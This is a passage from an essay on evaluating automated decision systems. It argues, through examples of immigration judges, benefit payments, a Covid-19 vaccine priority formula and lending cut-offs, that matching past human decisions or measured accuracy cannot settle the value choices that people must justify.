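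Past decisions are an even weaker standard. A machine that perfectly matched the harshest Miami immigration judge would look very unreliable when measured against the most generous one, and matching their average would not ensure that it decided any individual case correctly. Medicine has milder versions of this problem. Lenskjold and colleagues ask whether an error rate means much for knee osteoarthritis, since experts disagree about individual X-rays and still debate the diagnostic criteria.

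The 2.5 percent figure could still justify letting the machine pay the clear cases and send the rest to an official, provided somebody can tell which cases are clear without asking three officials each time. But the figure depends on people who could defend their answers under the rule, and it goes out of date when they change how they read the rule. Once the official accepts that money Ben owes in tax doesn't count as savings, some of the 156 matching answers may be wrong, even though the machine hasn't changed.

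Nussberger and colleagues describe a formula for distributing Covid-19 vaccines that put administrators ahead of frontline healthcare workers. The officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple set of rules that people had written by hand. People could see the mistake without waiting for infection data, because the order conflicted with an obvious reason for having priorities at all. An accurate forecast of who would fall ill could have helped set those priorities, but someone would still have had to decide how much weight to give risk at work compared with, say, age.

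Ordinary lending raises both sorts of question. The lender can check Carla's 40 percent risk of default against how often other people with that score default, but it can't check its 20 percent cut-off that way. People at the lender have to justify the cut-off, however accurate the model becomes.
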